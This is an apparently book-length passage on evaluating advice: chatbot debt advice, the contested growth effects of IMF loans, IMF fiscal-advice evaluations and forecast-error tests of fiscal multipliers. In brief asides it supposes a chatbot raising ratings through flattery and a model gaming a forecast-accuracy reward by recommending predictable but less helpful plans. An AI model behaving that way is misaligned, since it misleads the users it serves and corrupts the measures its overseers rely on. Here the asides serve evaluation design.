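Soon after an AI gives advice, its developer sees whether the user comes back, how she rates the reply, and whether she reports having followed it. Each could serve as a surrogate for whether she is better off a year later.

Comparability is the most doubtful assumption when the early measure is return visits. A woman who has cleared her debts has no reason to ask about them again, while a man whose repayment plan is failing may return every week. More visits could therefore go with lower debt for some users and higher debt for others, and the developer can change the link at any time by adding reminders. With ratings, surrogacy is more doubtful, because flattery can raise them without improving the user's finances.

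Following advice helps only if the advice is good, so reported adherence can mislead even though it seems closer to the outcome. Suppose that clients of human debt counsellors who followed the advice owed £1,000 less after a year than those who did not. A developer who applied that figure to a chatbot would estimate that it cut debt by £100 per user for every 10 percentage points it added to adherence. The estimate would be the same for a new version that raised adherence by being more persuasive but no more accurate. If its advice was worse than the counsellors', that version could increase users' debt.

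Financial records make better early measures. Health records would do the same for medical advice, and clinicians' error rates are another candidate. But financial records can also mislead. Suppose a chatbot advises a man who owes £5,000 at 1% interest a month to repay it over five years instead of two. His monthly payment falls from £235 to £111, so he is less likely to miss one in the first six months, but he will pay about £1,670 in interest instead of £650. An index based only on missed payments would count this as a success. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures that capture different routes to the outcome, so the developer could add the total amount the man has agreed to repay.

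Records like these also have a long history, which thumbs-up clicks don't yet have. The older data for a surrogate index need not include anyone who used the product, so a developer could use credit files from before chatbots existed to estimate the link between missed payments and debts five years later.

Two problems would remain even with good records. People may use an assistant for years, so it keeps affecting them after the developer's early measurements. Sigerson and colleagues point out that any permanent change to a service violates surrogacy in this way, and list it as an open problem. Short experiments also include too many heavy users. Someone who asks a chatbot about money once a year will rarely appear in a two-week test.

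The specialists agreed that a company cannot validate an index without running some experiments for the full period, and that even a few would be valuable. A developer could keep a small random group of users on an old version of its debt adviser, or without one, and compare their credit records with the prediction as the years pass. The choice of which experiments to continue matters too. Companies tend to end a trial quickly when the early results are clearly bad, a practice that would have stopped Job Corps while the participants were still in class. As a result, they have little long-run evidence on products that did badly at first.

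## IMF loans: estimating effects when nothing can be randomised

In most of the cases so far, researchers could check other methods against a randomised trial. No such trial exists for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because the fund can't choose at random which countries in crisis to help. Economists have used other methods for more than forty years to estimate how its programmes affect economic growth, and they still disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative.

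### What a programme is and who asks for one

The IMF, founded in 1944, lends to governments that are short of the foreign currency they need to pay for imports and debts, and in return they agree to change their policies. Stubbs, Reinsberg and colleagues (2018), in *How to evaluate the effects of IMF conditionality*, explain that a programme typically lasts from six months to three years and that the fund pays out the loan in instalments as the government meets the conditions. Some conditions are targets, such as a limit on foreign borrowing, which a government can meet in various ways. Others require a specific reform, such as selling a state-owned company. Morocco's programme in 2013 had four conditions and Romania's in 2004 had 126. Balima and Sokolova (2020), in *IMF Programs and Economic Growth*, count about 1,300 programmes in more than 150 countries.

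Countries borrow when they are in trouble, so growth in the typical borrower is lowest around the time the programme begins and then recovers. This is the Ashenfelter dip again, with countries in place of trainees. In an invented example, a country's economy shrinks by 3% in the year before it borrows and grows by 1% two years later, while countries without programmes grow by 4%. Comparing the borrower with its own past suggests that the programme added 4 points to growth, while comparing it with the other countries suggests that the programme took away 3. If the country would have grown by 0.5% without the loan, the true effect is a gain of half a point, far from both estimates.

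### Early comparisons and the critique of 1986

The first studies used these two comparisons, and the fund's own staff carried out almost all of them. An appendix to *IMF Programs and Economic Growth in the DRC* (2020) lists nine studies that compared growth before and after a programme. Three found a positive effect and six found none. Of the eight that compared countries with and without programmes, one found a positive effect, one found a negative effect and six found none.

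Goldstein and Montiel (1986), in *Evaluating Fund Stabilization Programs with Multicountry Data*, warned that countries without programmes can serve as a control group only after researchers have removed the selection bias. They proposed estimating a rule for how governments outside programmes usually change their policies when, for example, inflation rises or reserves fall. Researchers can use the rule to predict what the borrowers would have done without the IMF, and then how their economies would have grown. The method's weakness is its assumption that a government in a severe crisis would have followed the same rule as governments outside programmes.

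### Modelling the decision to borrow

A government may borrow for reasons that no database records, such as a determination to reform. In *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth* (2000), Przeworski and Vreeland tried to correct for such reasons with a selection model, a method the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s.

1. Use recorded facts, such as foreign reserves, to predict the probability that a country is in a programme in a given year.
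2. Estimate the strength of the unrecorded reasons from how surprising the country's choice was. If these reasons follow a bell curve, their average among borrowers with the same predicted probability is φ(z) ÷ Φ(z). Here Φ(z) is the predicted probability, z is the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to it, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point.
3. Add this number to the growth regression, so that the regression can separate the influence of the unrecorded reasons from the effect of the programme.

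A country that borrowed when its predicted probability was 10% must have had strong unrecorded reasons, on average 1.75 standard deviations above the norm, compared with 0.19 for a country whose predicted probability was 90%. Przeworski and Vreeland made two corrections of this kind, because a government has to ask for a programme and the IMF has to agree. They found that growth was lower while a country was in a programme. After leaving, countries grew faster than if they had stayed, but no faster than if they had never joined.

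Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone later reanalysed the data with a model in which a government considers how the IMF is likely to respond before deciding whether to ask for a loan. They found that programmes raised growth, by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points a year according to the fund's own evaluators. An assumption about what governments expect was therefore enough to change the estimated effect from a loss to a large gain. The method also relies heavily on assuming that unmeasured influences follow a bell curve, unless researchers can find something that affects growth only through borrowing.

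### Loans to political friends

Such a variable is called an instrument. The lottery is one in a trial where some people ignore the offer. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee (2005) used measures of a country's closeness to the IMF's most powerful members, and found that more time in IMF programmes reduced growth and weakened democracy and the rule of law. Others have used how often a country votes with the United States at the United Nations, since countries friendly to the United States seem to get programmes more easily.

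The calculation is the same as dividing an intention-to-treat effect by uptake. Suppose that friends of the United States are in programmes in 40% of years and other countries in 20%, and that the friends grow 0.2 points more slowly. The estimated effect of a programme is −0.2 ÷ 0.2, or 1 point less growth a year. But friendship could also slow growth directly, perhaps because foreign aid keeps a bad government in office. If this direct effect lowers growth by 0.3 points a year, the friends' extra years in programmes must have raised their average growth by 0.1 points, and the true effect of a programme is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5 points more growth a year. Dividing by 0.2 makes the error from ignoring a direct effect five times as large.

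Even a perfect political instrument would measure only the effect of programmes that countries got because of their connections. Stubbs and colleagues point out that these programmes may work less well than others.

Axel Dreher (2006) separated the effects of being in a programme, receiving the money and complying with the conditions, which most studies had combined. He found that programmes reduced growth and that the loans had no effect. He also found weak evidence that compliance reduced the loss in growth. However, compliance has its own selection bias, because a government is more likely to meet its targets when the harvest is good and the country is at peace.

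### The compound instrument

It is hard to find a characteristic of a country that affects its borrowing and nothing else. Valentin Lang, and later Stubbs and colleagues, looked for a source of variation within the IMF instead. The fund has more money to spare in some years than in others, and it lends more eagerly when it has plenty. A year of plenty is the same for every country, so its effect on growth is impossible to separate from everything else that happened in the world that year. But it should matter more to countries that borrow regularly. The instrument therefore multiplies the two:

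instrument = share of years the country spends in programmes × IMF's spare resources that year

Some versions use the number of countries borrowing from the fund in place of its resources. The table shows the logic with invented figures.

| Invented figures | IMF has ample money | IMF is short of money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular borrowers: share in a programme | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
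| Rare borrowers: share in a programme | 12% | 8% | +4 points |
| Regular borrowers: growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | −0.4 points |
| Rare borrowers: growth | 3.0% | 3.1% | −0.1 points |

Ample IMF money raised the rate of borrowing by 16 percentage points more among regular borrowers than among rare ones, and lowered their annual growth by 0.3 points more. Dividing −0.3 by 0.16 gives the estimated effect of a programme, a loss of about 1.9 points of growth a year. Comparing each group with itself removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as how well their courts work. Subtracting the rare borrowers' change removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a world recession.

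This method works only if the fund's resources change who borrows, they affect regular borrowers' growth only through the programmes, and the growth of regular and rare borrowers would have moved in parallel if those resources had never changed. The argument for the second condition is that member governments decide how much to commit to the IMF in reviews every five years, which have little to do with events in any one borrower.

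Stubbs and colleagues built a second instrument of the same kind for the number of conditions, because the fund tends to impose more of them when it is short of money. They used one equation to predict whether a country was in a programme, a second to predict its number of conditions and a third to relate both predictions to the outcome. With data on 132 developing countries from 1990 to 2014, they estimated that each extra condition reduced government spending on education by 0.05% of GDP. (That is the figure in their abstract. Their introduction gives 0.08%.)

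### Trends that coincide by chance

Christian and Barrett (2024), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, object to instruments of this type. Their main example is Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's study of whether American food aid causes conflict. Its instrument was the size of the American wheat harvest multiplied by how often a country received food aid. Nunn and Qian reported more conflict among regular recipients in years after large harvests. But large harvests came in runs of years, and so did wars, so the 36 years of data are not 36 separate experiments. Christian and Barrett point out that the same data also show a single era of large harvests that coincided with an era of frequent conflict, during which the United States sent more food to countries at war.

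Two slow cycles can easily coincide by chance. Subtracting the change among rare recipients does not solve the problem if whatever made the era violent affected regular recipients more. In *Revisiting the effect of food aid on conflict*, an earlier version of the paper, Christian and Barrett used simulations to show that the method can find a link when the true effect is zero or has the opposite sign.

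The IMF's resources also change slowly. In the mid-2000s the fund had few borrowers and ample spare money, while high commodity prices were raising growth in many poor countries. If regular borrowers depend more on commodities than rare borrowers do, the instrumental-variable estimate of the programmes' effect will include part of that boom. Adding countries wouldn't help, because all 132 share the same 25 yearly values of the fund's resources, which cover only a few cycles.

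Stubbs and colleagues knew of the objection and plotted the trends. Education spending had followed similar paths in countries with many conditions and countries with few, and neither conditions nor spending seemed to follow the IMF's resources. This is some reassurance about education, but inspecting a graph of 25 years would reveal only an obvious coincidence between trends. Anyone using the instrument to study growth would have to check the trends in growth separately.

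### The range of estimates

Balima and Sokolova collected 994 estimates of the effect of IMF loans on economic growth from 36 studies. The average is a gain of 0.36 percentage points a year, but 5% of the estimates are losses of more than 1.5 points and another 5% are gains of more than 2.7 points.

| Effect on annual growth, in percentage points | Average of all estimates | Average with each study counting equally |
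|---|---|---|
| All estimates | +0.36 | +0.21 |
| Under 2 years | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| 2 to 9 years | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| 10 years or more | +1.65 | +0.96 |
| Ordinary loans, mostly to middle-income countries | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| Cheap loans to poor countries | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Studies with an IMF employee among the authors | +1.03 | +0.29 |

Results also depend on the method. The average is a gain of 0.89 points in studies that matched borrowers with similar non-borrowers, a gain of 0.11 in studies that used instruments, and a loss of 0.21 in studies that used Goldstein and Montiel's approach. Matching has the same weaknesses here as in the job training studies. One matching study, by Ruben Atoyan and Patrick Conway, had to drop 105 of its 181 programme observations because they had no similar non-borrower.

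The newest estimate comes from Fernández Salguero (2026), in *IMF Programs and Growth*, a preprint that reanalyses the same 994 estimates. When he treated them as independent, the average effect was a gain of 0.26 points (0.20 to 0.31). But one study supplied 120 of the estimates, all of them from much the same data. If the errors in those estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 contain about as much information as two independent estimates:

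120 ÷ (1 + 119 × 0.5) = 2.0

Fernández Salguero combined the estimates within each study, assuming that correlation, and the average fell to 0.10 (interval −0.08 to 0.26). Another model that allows for the correlation gives 0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16). He concludes that the literature doesn't establish a positive average effect or prove that the effect is zero. This seems right, but the true uncertainty is probably larger, because his corrections only allow for overlap within a study, and the 36 studies also share many of the same countries and crises.

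He also tried adjusting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, which reduced the average to 0.02. This figure deserves less weight because the dataset mixes estimates of the effect of being in a programme with estimates of the effect of a slightly larger loan. The loan-size estimates are naturally small and can look very precise, so a method that gives the most weight to precise estimates moves the average towards them.

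### The IMF's evaluation of its own programmes

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the programmes of 2008 to 2019 in *Growth and Adjustment in IMF-Supported Programs* (2021). It compared growth against two standards.

The first was a benchmark for each country, based on its own past growth and on outside influences such as world demand. The chapter *Growth and Adjustment Outcomes of IMF-Supported Programs* found that the median country with an ordinary loan grew 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than its benchmark, while the median poor country with a cheap loan grew 0.9 points faster. Only 24 of the 120 differences were statistically significant. The office concluded that, outside major crises, most programmes had kept output roughly in line with the benchmark.

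According to a footnote, the benchmark is not meant to be a counterfactual, and it would be a poor one. Latvia's boom before 2008 was unsustainable and would have ended with or without the IMF, but the benchmark doesn't account for how much a country needed to cut back. It can also make a programme look more effective than it was. Ghana beat its benchmark partly because new mines opened and the harvest was good.

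The second standard was an estimate of growth without a programme, based on propensity scores for 152 countries. *Assessing the Growth Impact of IMF-Supported Programs* reports that completed programmes raised growth by about 0.7 points a year. This is compatible with the first result. If countries with ordinary loans grew 1.5 points below their norm and the programme added 0.7, they would have grown about 2.2 points below it without the IMF, though the data can't confirm that figure.

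The estimate of 0.7 may also be too high because it covers only completed programmes. This leaves out some of the unluckiest countries, such as Ukraine, whose 2014 programme went off track amid political unrest and war. The gain was smaller when the office included programmes that had gone off track. The office took this as a sign that carrying out the programme matters, but selection bias would produce the same pattern.

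The Bretton Woods Project's *Independent Evaluation Office downplays IMF's promotion of austerity* (2021) criticised the IMF's evaluation office for not finding the fund's demands for spending cuts excessive. Comparing a loan programme with no programme can't settle that complaint, because it doesn't show whether the same loan with gentler cuts would have worked better.

### Why forty years of work has not settled the sign

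Growth is noisy and there are few countries. Suppose that growth among countries in crisis has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even if the IMF chose borrowers by lottery, a study would need about 500 borrowers and 500 rejected applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 points. With an instrument that changes the chance of borrowing by only 16 percentage points, as in the invented example, it would need about 40 times as many. The fund's 1,300 programmes also amount to far fewer than 1,300 independent cases, because many countries borrow repeatedly and crises tend to hit several countries at once. In 2008 and 2009 alone, the fund approved 18 programmes in response to the global financial crisis.

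Even with enough countries, each method would still rely on an assumption about what would have happened without the loan, and a reasonable change to that assumption can move the estimate by more than the likely size of the effect. With no trial to check against, two economists who disagree about why governments borrow can both defend their results indefinitely.

Studies may also be estimating different things. A loan with four conditions and a loan with 126 can have opposite effects, and so can the same loan after one year and after ten. The IMF also affects countries without programmes. Investors may lend to them more readily because the fund would step in if something went wrong, so comparing borrowers with non-borrowers can't measure the effect of the IMF's existence.

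### AI advice to governments

If a finance ministry asked an AI system whether to cut fuel subsidies, the effect of the advice would be hard to estimate for the same reasons. The ministry might have asked because its budget was already in trouble, and many other things would affect the economy afterwards. Even if 30 ministries agreed to let chance decide which 15 of them got the system, a trial with the same SD of 4 points could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points of growth a year or more, which is more than any advice is likely to achieve.

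Having more ministries would help less than it seems if they all used the same model. A mistake in its reasoning about subsidies would reach all of them at once, just as 120 estimates from one study share the same flaws. The ministries' decisions would also affect one another. If 30 governments followed the same advice to cut spending in the same year, each would export less to the others, and comparing them would not show the whole loss.

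*Evaluating the Impact of Non-Financial IMF Programs Using the Synthetic Control Method* (Newiak and Willems, 2017), a study by IMF economists, is the closest precedent for testing advice to governments separately from money. It examined programmes that came without a loan, in countries that were not in crisis. To estimate what would have happened without the programme, it compared each country with a weighted average of other countries whose past resembled its own. This removes much of the selection bias that comes from crises. But there were few such programmes, and they combined advice with monitoring and the fund's public approval, which may reassure investors even if the advice is useless.

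The compound instrument might work better for an AI company's ordinary users than it does for countries. Chatbots sometimes go offline for an hour or two, and an outage matters more to people who rely on them every day, so an evaluator could multiply the outages by each person's usual use. Hundreds of short, scattered outages are much less likely than one slow cycle to coincide with some other trend. The method could measure effects that appear quickly, such as a change in the number of mistakes in a day's work. It would be useless for studying a ministry, which takes months to prepare a budget and can wait an afternoon for the chatbot to return.

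Evaluators can still run trials on smaller decisions within a government. A tax authority could randomly choose which of its 200 local offices get AI advice on which firms to audit, and compare the revenue. Before consulting an AI system on a national budget, a ministry could at least write down what it intended to do. The record would show what the advice changed, though not whether the economy was better off for it.

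## IMF policy advice: judging the reasoning, the uptake and the forecasts

The IMF also advises countries that don't borrow from it. Economists disagree about whether its loans raise growth, so they are unlikely to be able to measure the effect of a few paragraphs of advice. The fund's own evaluators have mostly judged the advice on criteria such as whether staff explained their reasoning, whether similar countries got similar recommendations and whether governments acted on them. In 2013 two IMF economists instead compared the growth forecasts behind the advice with actual growth.

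### The country reports and their evaluators

Article IV of the IMF's founding agreement makes the fund responsible for monitoring its members' economic policies. A team of economists led by a mission chief regularly visits each country, talks to its officials and writes a report. One section, the staff appraisal, sets out what the team thinks the government should do. Much of the advice concerns the budget, particularly whether to tighten it (by cutting spending or raising taxes), loosen it or leave it alone.

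The IMF created its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001. The office is independent of the fund's management and staff and works at arm's length from the Executive Board, which represents the member governments. Its budget is separate, at about 0.5% of the IMF's total, and it can see almost any internal document. Outside experts evaluate the office itself from time to time. The IMF pays for the office, which limits its independence, but a body with no ties to the fund would struggle to get the documents.

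The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025) covers the advice of 2008 to 2023 and applies three criteria:

- Relevance: whether the advice suited members' needs as circumstances changed.
- Consistency: whether the advice to individual countries matched the fund's message to the world.
- Evenhandedness: whether countries in similar circumstances got similar advice.

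The evaluators closely read reports on 35 countries and two currency unions from six periods. They also interviewed staff, officials and outside experts, surveyed governments and mission chiefs, and used language models to classify the advice in every published report.

### Classifying 3,115 reports with language models

Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2025), in *Reading the Fund*, a background paper for the evaluation, describe how they classified 3,115 reports on 193 countries from 1998 to 2023:

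1. They extracted the staff appraisal from each report, because it contains the team's own recommendations and not just a description of the government's plans.
2. They gave each appraisal to three models: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Each model had to reason about the text, label the advice as "tighten", "neutral", "loosen" or "unclear", and rate its own certainty from 0 to 100. It labelled the advice for the near term (the current year and the next) separately from the advice for later years.
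3. They kept the label that at least two models had chosen. If all three models disagreed, they used o1's label.

To check the results, the three researchers labelled 105 randomly chosen reports by hand. The models matched the researchers' majority label in 86% of cases, for both the near term and the medium term. But about 70% of the near-term recommendations in the sample and about 85% of the medium-term ones were calls to tighten. A program that always answered "tighten" would have done about as well as the models on the medium term, though clearly worse on the near term. For advice on monetary policy, the match rate was only 66%.

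In about a third of the disagreements, the researchers had chosen "unclear" and the models had given a definite answer. The researchers seem to have found about five unclear near-term recommendations in their 105 reports, while the models' majority label was "unclear" only about five times in the whole collection. A model that finds a recommendation in vague text is a poor tool for detecting vagueness. Vagueness turned out to be one of the evaluators' main complaints, and they based that complaint on their own reading.

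| Share of reports | Near term: tighten | Near term: neutral | Near term: loosen | Medium term: tighten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 62% | 19% | 19% | 87% |
| Middle-income countries | 75% | 13% | 11% | 96% |
| Low-income countries | 75% | 17% | 8% | 94% |
| All | 72% | 16% | 12% | 93% |

Amgalan and colleagues then estimated how the near-term advice varied with economic conditions. According to standard theory, a government should tighten its budget when the economy is overheating or its debt is high, and loosen it in a slump if it can afford to. The advice followed this pattern on average. The chance of a recommendation to tighten rose by about 1 percentage point for each point that output rose relative to the economy's normal capacity, and by about 0.2 points for each extra point of debt relative to GDP. A country with debt of 100% of GDP was therefore roughly 9 points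 more likely to get that recommendation than one with debt of 60%.

The advice responded most to the economic cycle in advanced economies and hardly at all in low-income countries. This may be a failure of evenhandedness, or it may be because poor countries often can't borrow to spend more in a slump and estimates of their normal capacity are unreliable. The regression can identify a report whose advice is unusual for a country in that position, but someone has to read the report to find out whether the staff had a good reason.

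IMF advice also varied with where the mission chief, who leads the team, had studied. American economists call universities with a Keynesian tradition "saltwater" and those with a monetarist or neoclassical one "freshwater". Amgalan and colleagues found that mission chiefs with a saltwater education were more likely to recommend loosening policy in a slump and tightening it in a boom, even after adjusting for economic conditions. The IMF doesn't assign mission chiefs at random, so some of this may reflect which countries they went to. If the effect is real, two countries in the same position could get different advice because their mission chiefs had studied at different universities.

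### What the evaluators found

The evaluators' overall verdict was favourable. They praised the IMF for calling early for government spending in the financial crisis of 2008–09 and again in the pandemic. They also approved of the change in its budget advice, which had been mainly about debt before 2008 and now also considered the economic cycle and long-term needs such as infrastructure.

They were more critical of the individual reports. In 2009, while the fund was urging the world to spend, between 40% and 60% of its reports on middle-income and low-income countries recommended tightening. In about half of the countries they studied closely, recent reports gave little or no reason for the direction and size of the change they recommended. A 2010 report on New Zealand called for early and heavy tightening without discussing its effect on growth. A 2012 report on Japan asserted without support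 that the government had little room to borrow. A 2009 report on Germany did much better, ranking possible stimulus measures by cost-effectiveness, uncertainty and speed.

The evaluators also found that staff treated countries unevenly. When countries had repeatedly broken their own budget rules, staff pointed this out in some reports but not in others. Staff discussed military spending in some countries with large deficits and debts but not in others whose finances were as bad or worse. These comparisons show that staff either weren't applying a common standard or weren't explaining why they departed from it, though they don't show which advice was right.

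### Did governments act on the advice?

Many country reports include a table in which staff record what happened to their earlier recommendations. The evaluators used a language model to classify the entries and found that governments had partly implemented about 61% of the recommendations and fully implemented 16%. The figure was lower in the survey of governments, where under 60% said they had acted on the advice.

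But these numbers measure different things. The first is a share of recommendations, and the second is the share of governments that said they had acted on the IMF's advice at least half the time. If ten governments each act on 45% of their recommendations, uptake is 45% by the first measure and zero by the second. If each acts on 55%, uptake is 55% by the first and 100% by the second. "Partly implemented" could also cover anything from a draft law to a nearly finished reform. Staff have some interest in reporting that governments listen to them.

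Neither number shows that the IMF changed what a government did. Like the people who followed GPT-4o's advice, the government may have planned to do the same thing anyway. A finance minister may even have encouraged staff to recommend a reform so that she could use the report against her opponents. Governments may also agree with advice without acting on it. In the survey, 73% of governments said they agreed with the medium-term budget advice fully or more than half the time. That advice was nearly always to tighten budgets, yet public debt kept rising.

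Advisers and governments also disagreed about how realistic the advice was. Of the mission chiefs who answered the survey, 90% thought it took account of political limits and of what the country's administration could carry out. Fewer than half of the governments agreed. An evaluator who asked only the advisers would have seen no problem. It is easier for governments to blame unrealistic advice than to admit they failed to act, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

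Some mission chiefs argued that weaker recommendations would damage the fund's credibility. The evaluators answered that staff could offer the government several combinations of taxes and spending cuts that achieve the same total and let it choose. They don't say that staff should always recommend what is politically easy.

### Responses to the evaluation

The IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director on the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2025) welcomed the findings. Management fully supported two of the four recommendations, that staff should give clear budget advice that includes its expected effects and make more use of the IMF's analytical tools. It supported the other two, on debt risks and long-term spending, with qualifications about cost and the limits of the IMF's expertise. The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, believed that most country reports already met the standard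 for clarity. That doesn't fit well with the evaluators' finding that reasons were missing or thin in about half of the countries they studied. Checking the reports against an agreed checklist and counting how many pass could settle the disagreement.

The Bretton Woods Project's *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* was much more critical of the same document. It emphasised that the IMF had advised poorer countries to tighten fiscal policy while richer ones had more room to support their economies, and that staff seldom used the IMF's own methods for working out how a policy would affect rich and poor households. The evaluation supports both points. The project also criticised the IMF for favouring welfare payments aimed at the poorest over universal ones, and took the evaluation as confirming Oxfam research that found targeted payments exclude many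 people in need. But on this point the evaluators were reporting the opinion of campaign groups and think tanks, so the evaluation adds no new evidence.

### Judging advice without judging outcomes

The evaluation doesn't estimate how following the advice affected growth, debt or poverty, and the office plans to leave out such estimates again. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Monetary Policy* (2026), a draft plan from June, proposes to examine how the fund formed and delivered its advice on interest rates and related policies from 2015 to 2025, using country outcomes only as context. The plan includes interviews, case studies and more document analysis with language models. Given the 66% match rate on monetary advice in the earlier work, the evaluators will need to check the models' labels carefully.

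There is a good argument for leaving outcomes out of the evaluation, because they also depend on events such as wars and droughts. Suppose that good advice raises a country's chance of avoiding a recession from 50% to 60%. Four in ten of the countries that follow it will still have a recession, and half of those that don't follow it will avoid one. There are too few countries for even a randomised trial to detect such a difference reliably. Evaluators can read the reasoning in every report as soon as staff have written it. If they find a missing explanation, they can also tell staff what to fix, whereas a disappointing growth figure doesn't show what went wrong.

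Ignoring outcomes also protects against hindsight, but the evaluators didn't ignore them completely. They call the fund's turn towards budget cuts in 2010 and 2011 premature because growth remained weak and borrowing stayed cheap. That judgement rests partly on results nobody could have known in 2010.

The method's weakness is that a clear, consistent and well-argued report can still be wrong. In an earlier evaluation, the office found that the fund's monitoring of euro-area budgets before the debt crisis had been largely ineffective, because staff believed that deficits and trade imbalances wouldn't lead to a debt crisis within a currency union. An evaluator who shared that belief would have approved of the reasoning, because checking whether an adviser applies its economic model consistently does not test the model.

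### A test against forecasts

Forecasts make it possible to test the model because they can turn out to be wrong. When IMF staff recommend budget cuts, they also forecast growth, and the forecast assumes a fiscal multiplier, which is how much output falls for each unit of cuts. With a multiplier of 0.5, cuts worth 1% of GDP reduce output by 0.5%.

Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested the assumption in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). They took forecasts from the spring of 2010 for 26 European economies and subtracted the forecast growth over 2010 and 2011 from the actual growth. They then checked whether the errors were related to the budget tightening each country had planned. The plans were public when the forecasters did their work, so if the forecasters had allowed for them correctly, the errors should have been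 unrelated to the size of the tightening.

In an invented example, two countries would both grow by 3% without any cuts, and the forecaster assumes a multiplier of 0.5 when the true multiplier is 1.6.

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tightening, share of GDP | 1% | 4% |
| Forecast growth (multiplier of 0.5) | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Actual growth (multiplier of 1.6) | 1.4% | −3.4% |
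| Forecast error (actual minus forecast) | −1.1 points | −4.4 points |

For each extra point of tightening, growth falls short of the forecast by another 1.1 points, which is the difference between the assumed multiplier and the true one. In general:

forecast error = (assumed multiplier − true multiplier) × planned tightening + other errors

Blanchard and Leigh estimated the term in brackets at about −1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.6 to −0.6. Earlier IMF work had suggested that forecasters were assuming a multiplier of about 0.5, which would put the true value at about 1.6. Blanchard and Leigh concluded more cautiously that the multiplier was well above 1 early in the crisis, so forecasters had seriously underestimated the damage that budget cuts would do.

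The *Financial Times* argued that an earlier version of the result depended heavily on Greece and Germany. Greece had made deep cuts and done much worse than forecast, while Germany had loosened its budget and done better. Blanchard and Leigh reran the analysis with methods that give extreme cases less weight, and also without the countries in IMF programmes, and reported that the result held.

The European Commission offered a different explanation. The countries that planned the deepest cuts were also those whose borrowing costs later rose unexpectedly, which could have slowed their growth. Such shocks are among the "other errors" in the equation, and they bias the estimate if they are larger in countries that tightened more. When the Commission adjusted for the rise in borrowing costs, it found that the budget cuts explained little. But if the cuts weakened the economy and this frightened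 lenders, the rise in borrowing costs was partly an effect of the cuts, and adjusting for it would hide some of the damage. Blanchard and Leigh instead adjusted for signs of trouble that were already visible at the time of the forecasts, such as high debt and weak banks, and found a similar link between planned cuts and forecast errors. This is safer, but it can't rule out a shock that nobody could yet see.

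The relationship was also weaker for forecasts made later in the crisis. Blanchard and Leigh suggested that forecasters had learned from their mistakes and that multipliers had fallen as economies recovered. So a forecaster couldn't simply add the estimate of 1.1 to every future multiplier. The 26 countries also shared one crisis, so they are less informative than 26 separate cases would be.

Even a perfect estimate would show only that forecasters had misjudged how much the cuts would reduce output, not that the cuts were a mistake. A government that nobody will lend to may have no choice but to cut, and Blanchard and Leigh warned against reading their result as a verdict on any country's policy. Still, advice to cut quickly looks much less attractive if each euro of cuts reduces output by €1.60 rather than 50 cents. The test revealed a fault in the reasoning that a reader checking each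 report for clarity would probably have missed.

The IMF later built a tool that warns staff when a forecast implies an implausible multiplier. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the tool flagged problems in more than half of the sampled advanced economies where staff used it in 2022–23. In six of them (France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the United States), the forecasts seemed to assume that budget cuts would not reduce growth, or would even increase it, and staff did not explain why.

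### Applying these methods to AI advice

An evaluator could apply all of this to an AI adviser, and some of it more rigorously than the IMF's evaluators could. The clearest example is consistency. Amgalan and colleagues had to compare different countries and adjust for their circumstances, because nobody can send a different mission chief to Japan in 2012 and see whether the advice changes. An evaluator can give a chatbot the same debt problem a thousand times and change only the user's name, the order of the facts or the version of the model. If women get more cautious investment advice than men with identical finances, selection bias can't explain the difference. However, a chatbot that gave everyone the same bad advice would still pass this test.

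Written reasons are useful only if they influenced the decision. A mission chief can decide first and write the justification afterwards, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an answer it would have given anyway. The evaluator can test this by changing the fact the explanation relies on. If the chatbot says it recommends a consolidation loan because the user's credit card charges 30% interest, it should be less likely to recommend the loan when the card charges 5%.

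Chatbots seldom make forecasts precise enough to check. A developer could have the model record one with each important recommendation, such as "with this plan, the debt should be gone in 26 months", and follow up with users who consent. The developer could then use Blanchard and Leigh's method to test whether the errors grow with the strength of the advice. If people told to repay an extra £200 a month fall further behind the forecast than people told to repay an extra £50, the chatbot may be overestimating what large repayments achieve. The European Commission's objection would apply here too, because the chatbot might give the stricter plan to people whose jobs were less secure. European budgets could not be assigned at random, but the developer could avoid this problem by choosing at random between the two plans when both seem reasonable.

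Checking forecasts also requires no control group, so it costs little, but without one it can't measure the effect of the advice. A chatbot could predict every user's debt perfectly and leave them all no better off than they would have been without it. If a company rewarded its model for accurate forecasts, the model might also learn to recommend plans with predictable results over riskier ones that would help more.

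The evaluator needs access to the records, a budget that the people under review can't cut in response to a bad report, and the right to publish, all of which the IMF's evaluation office has. Access is harder to arrange for a chatbot, because its records contain users' private conversations. Without that access, outsiders can test the model's answers to invented questions but can't see what real people asked or what they did next.

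No evaluator could read millions of conversations, so language models would have to do most of the labeling, as they did with the 3,115 country reports. Using three models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each labels 80% of conversations correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of cases. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right in only 80%. With models trained on much the same text, the majority's accuracy will probably fall somewhere in between, and the models may also share the chatbot's mistakes. A model that has learned the same mistaken rule about pensions will mark the chatbot's answer as correct. The evaluators should therefore have people who know the subject label a random sample by hand, with enough rare cases that a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer.

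## Personal advice: a counselling programme for boys and a chatbot trial

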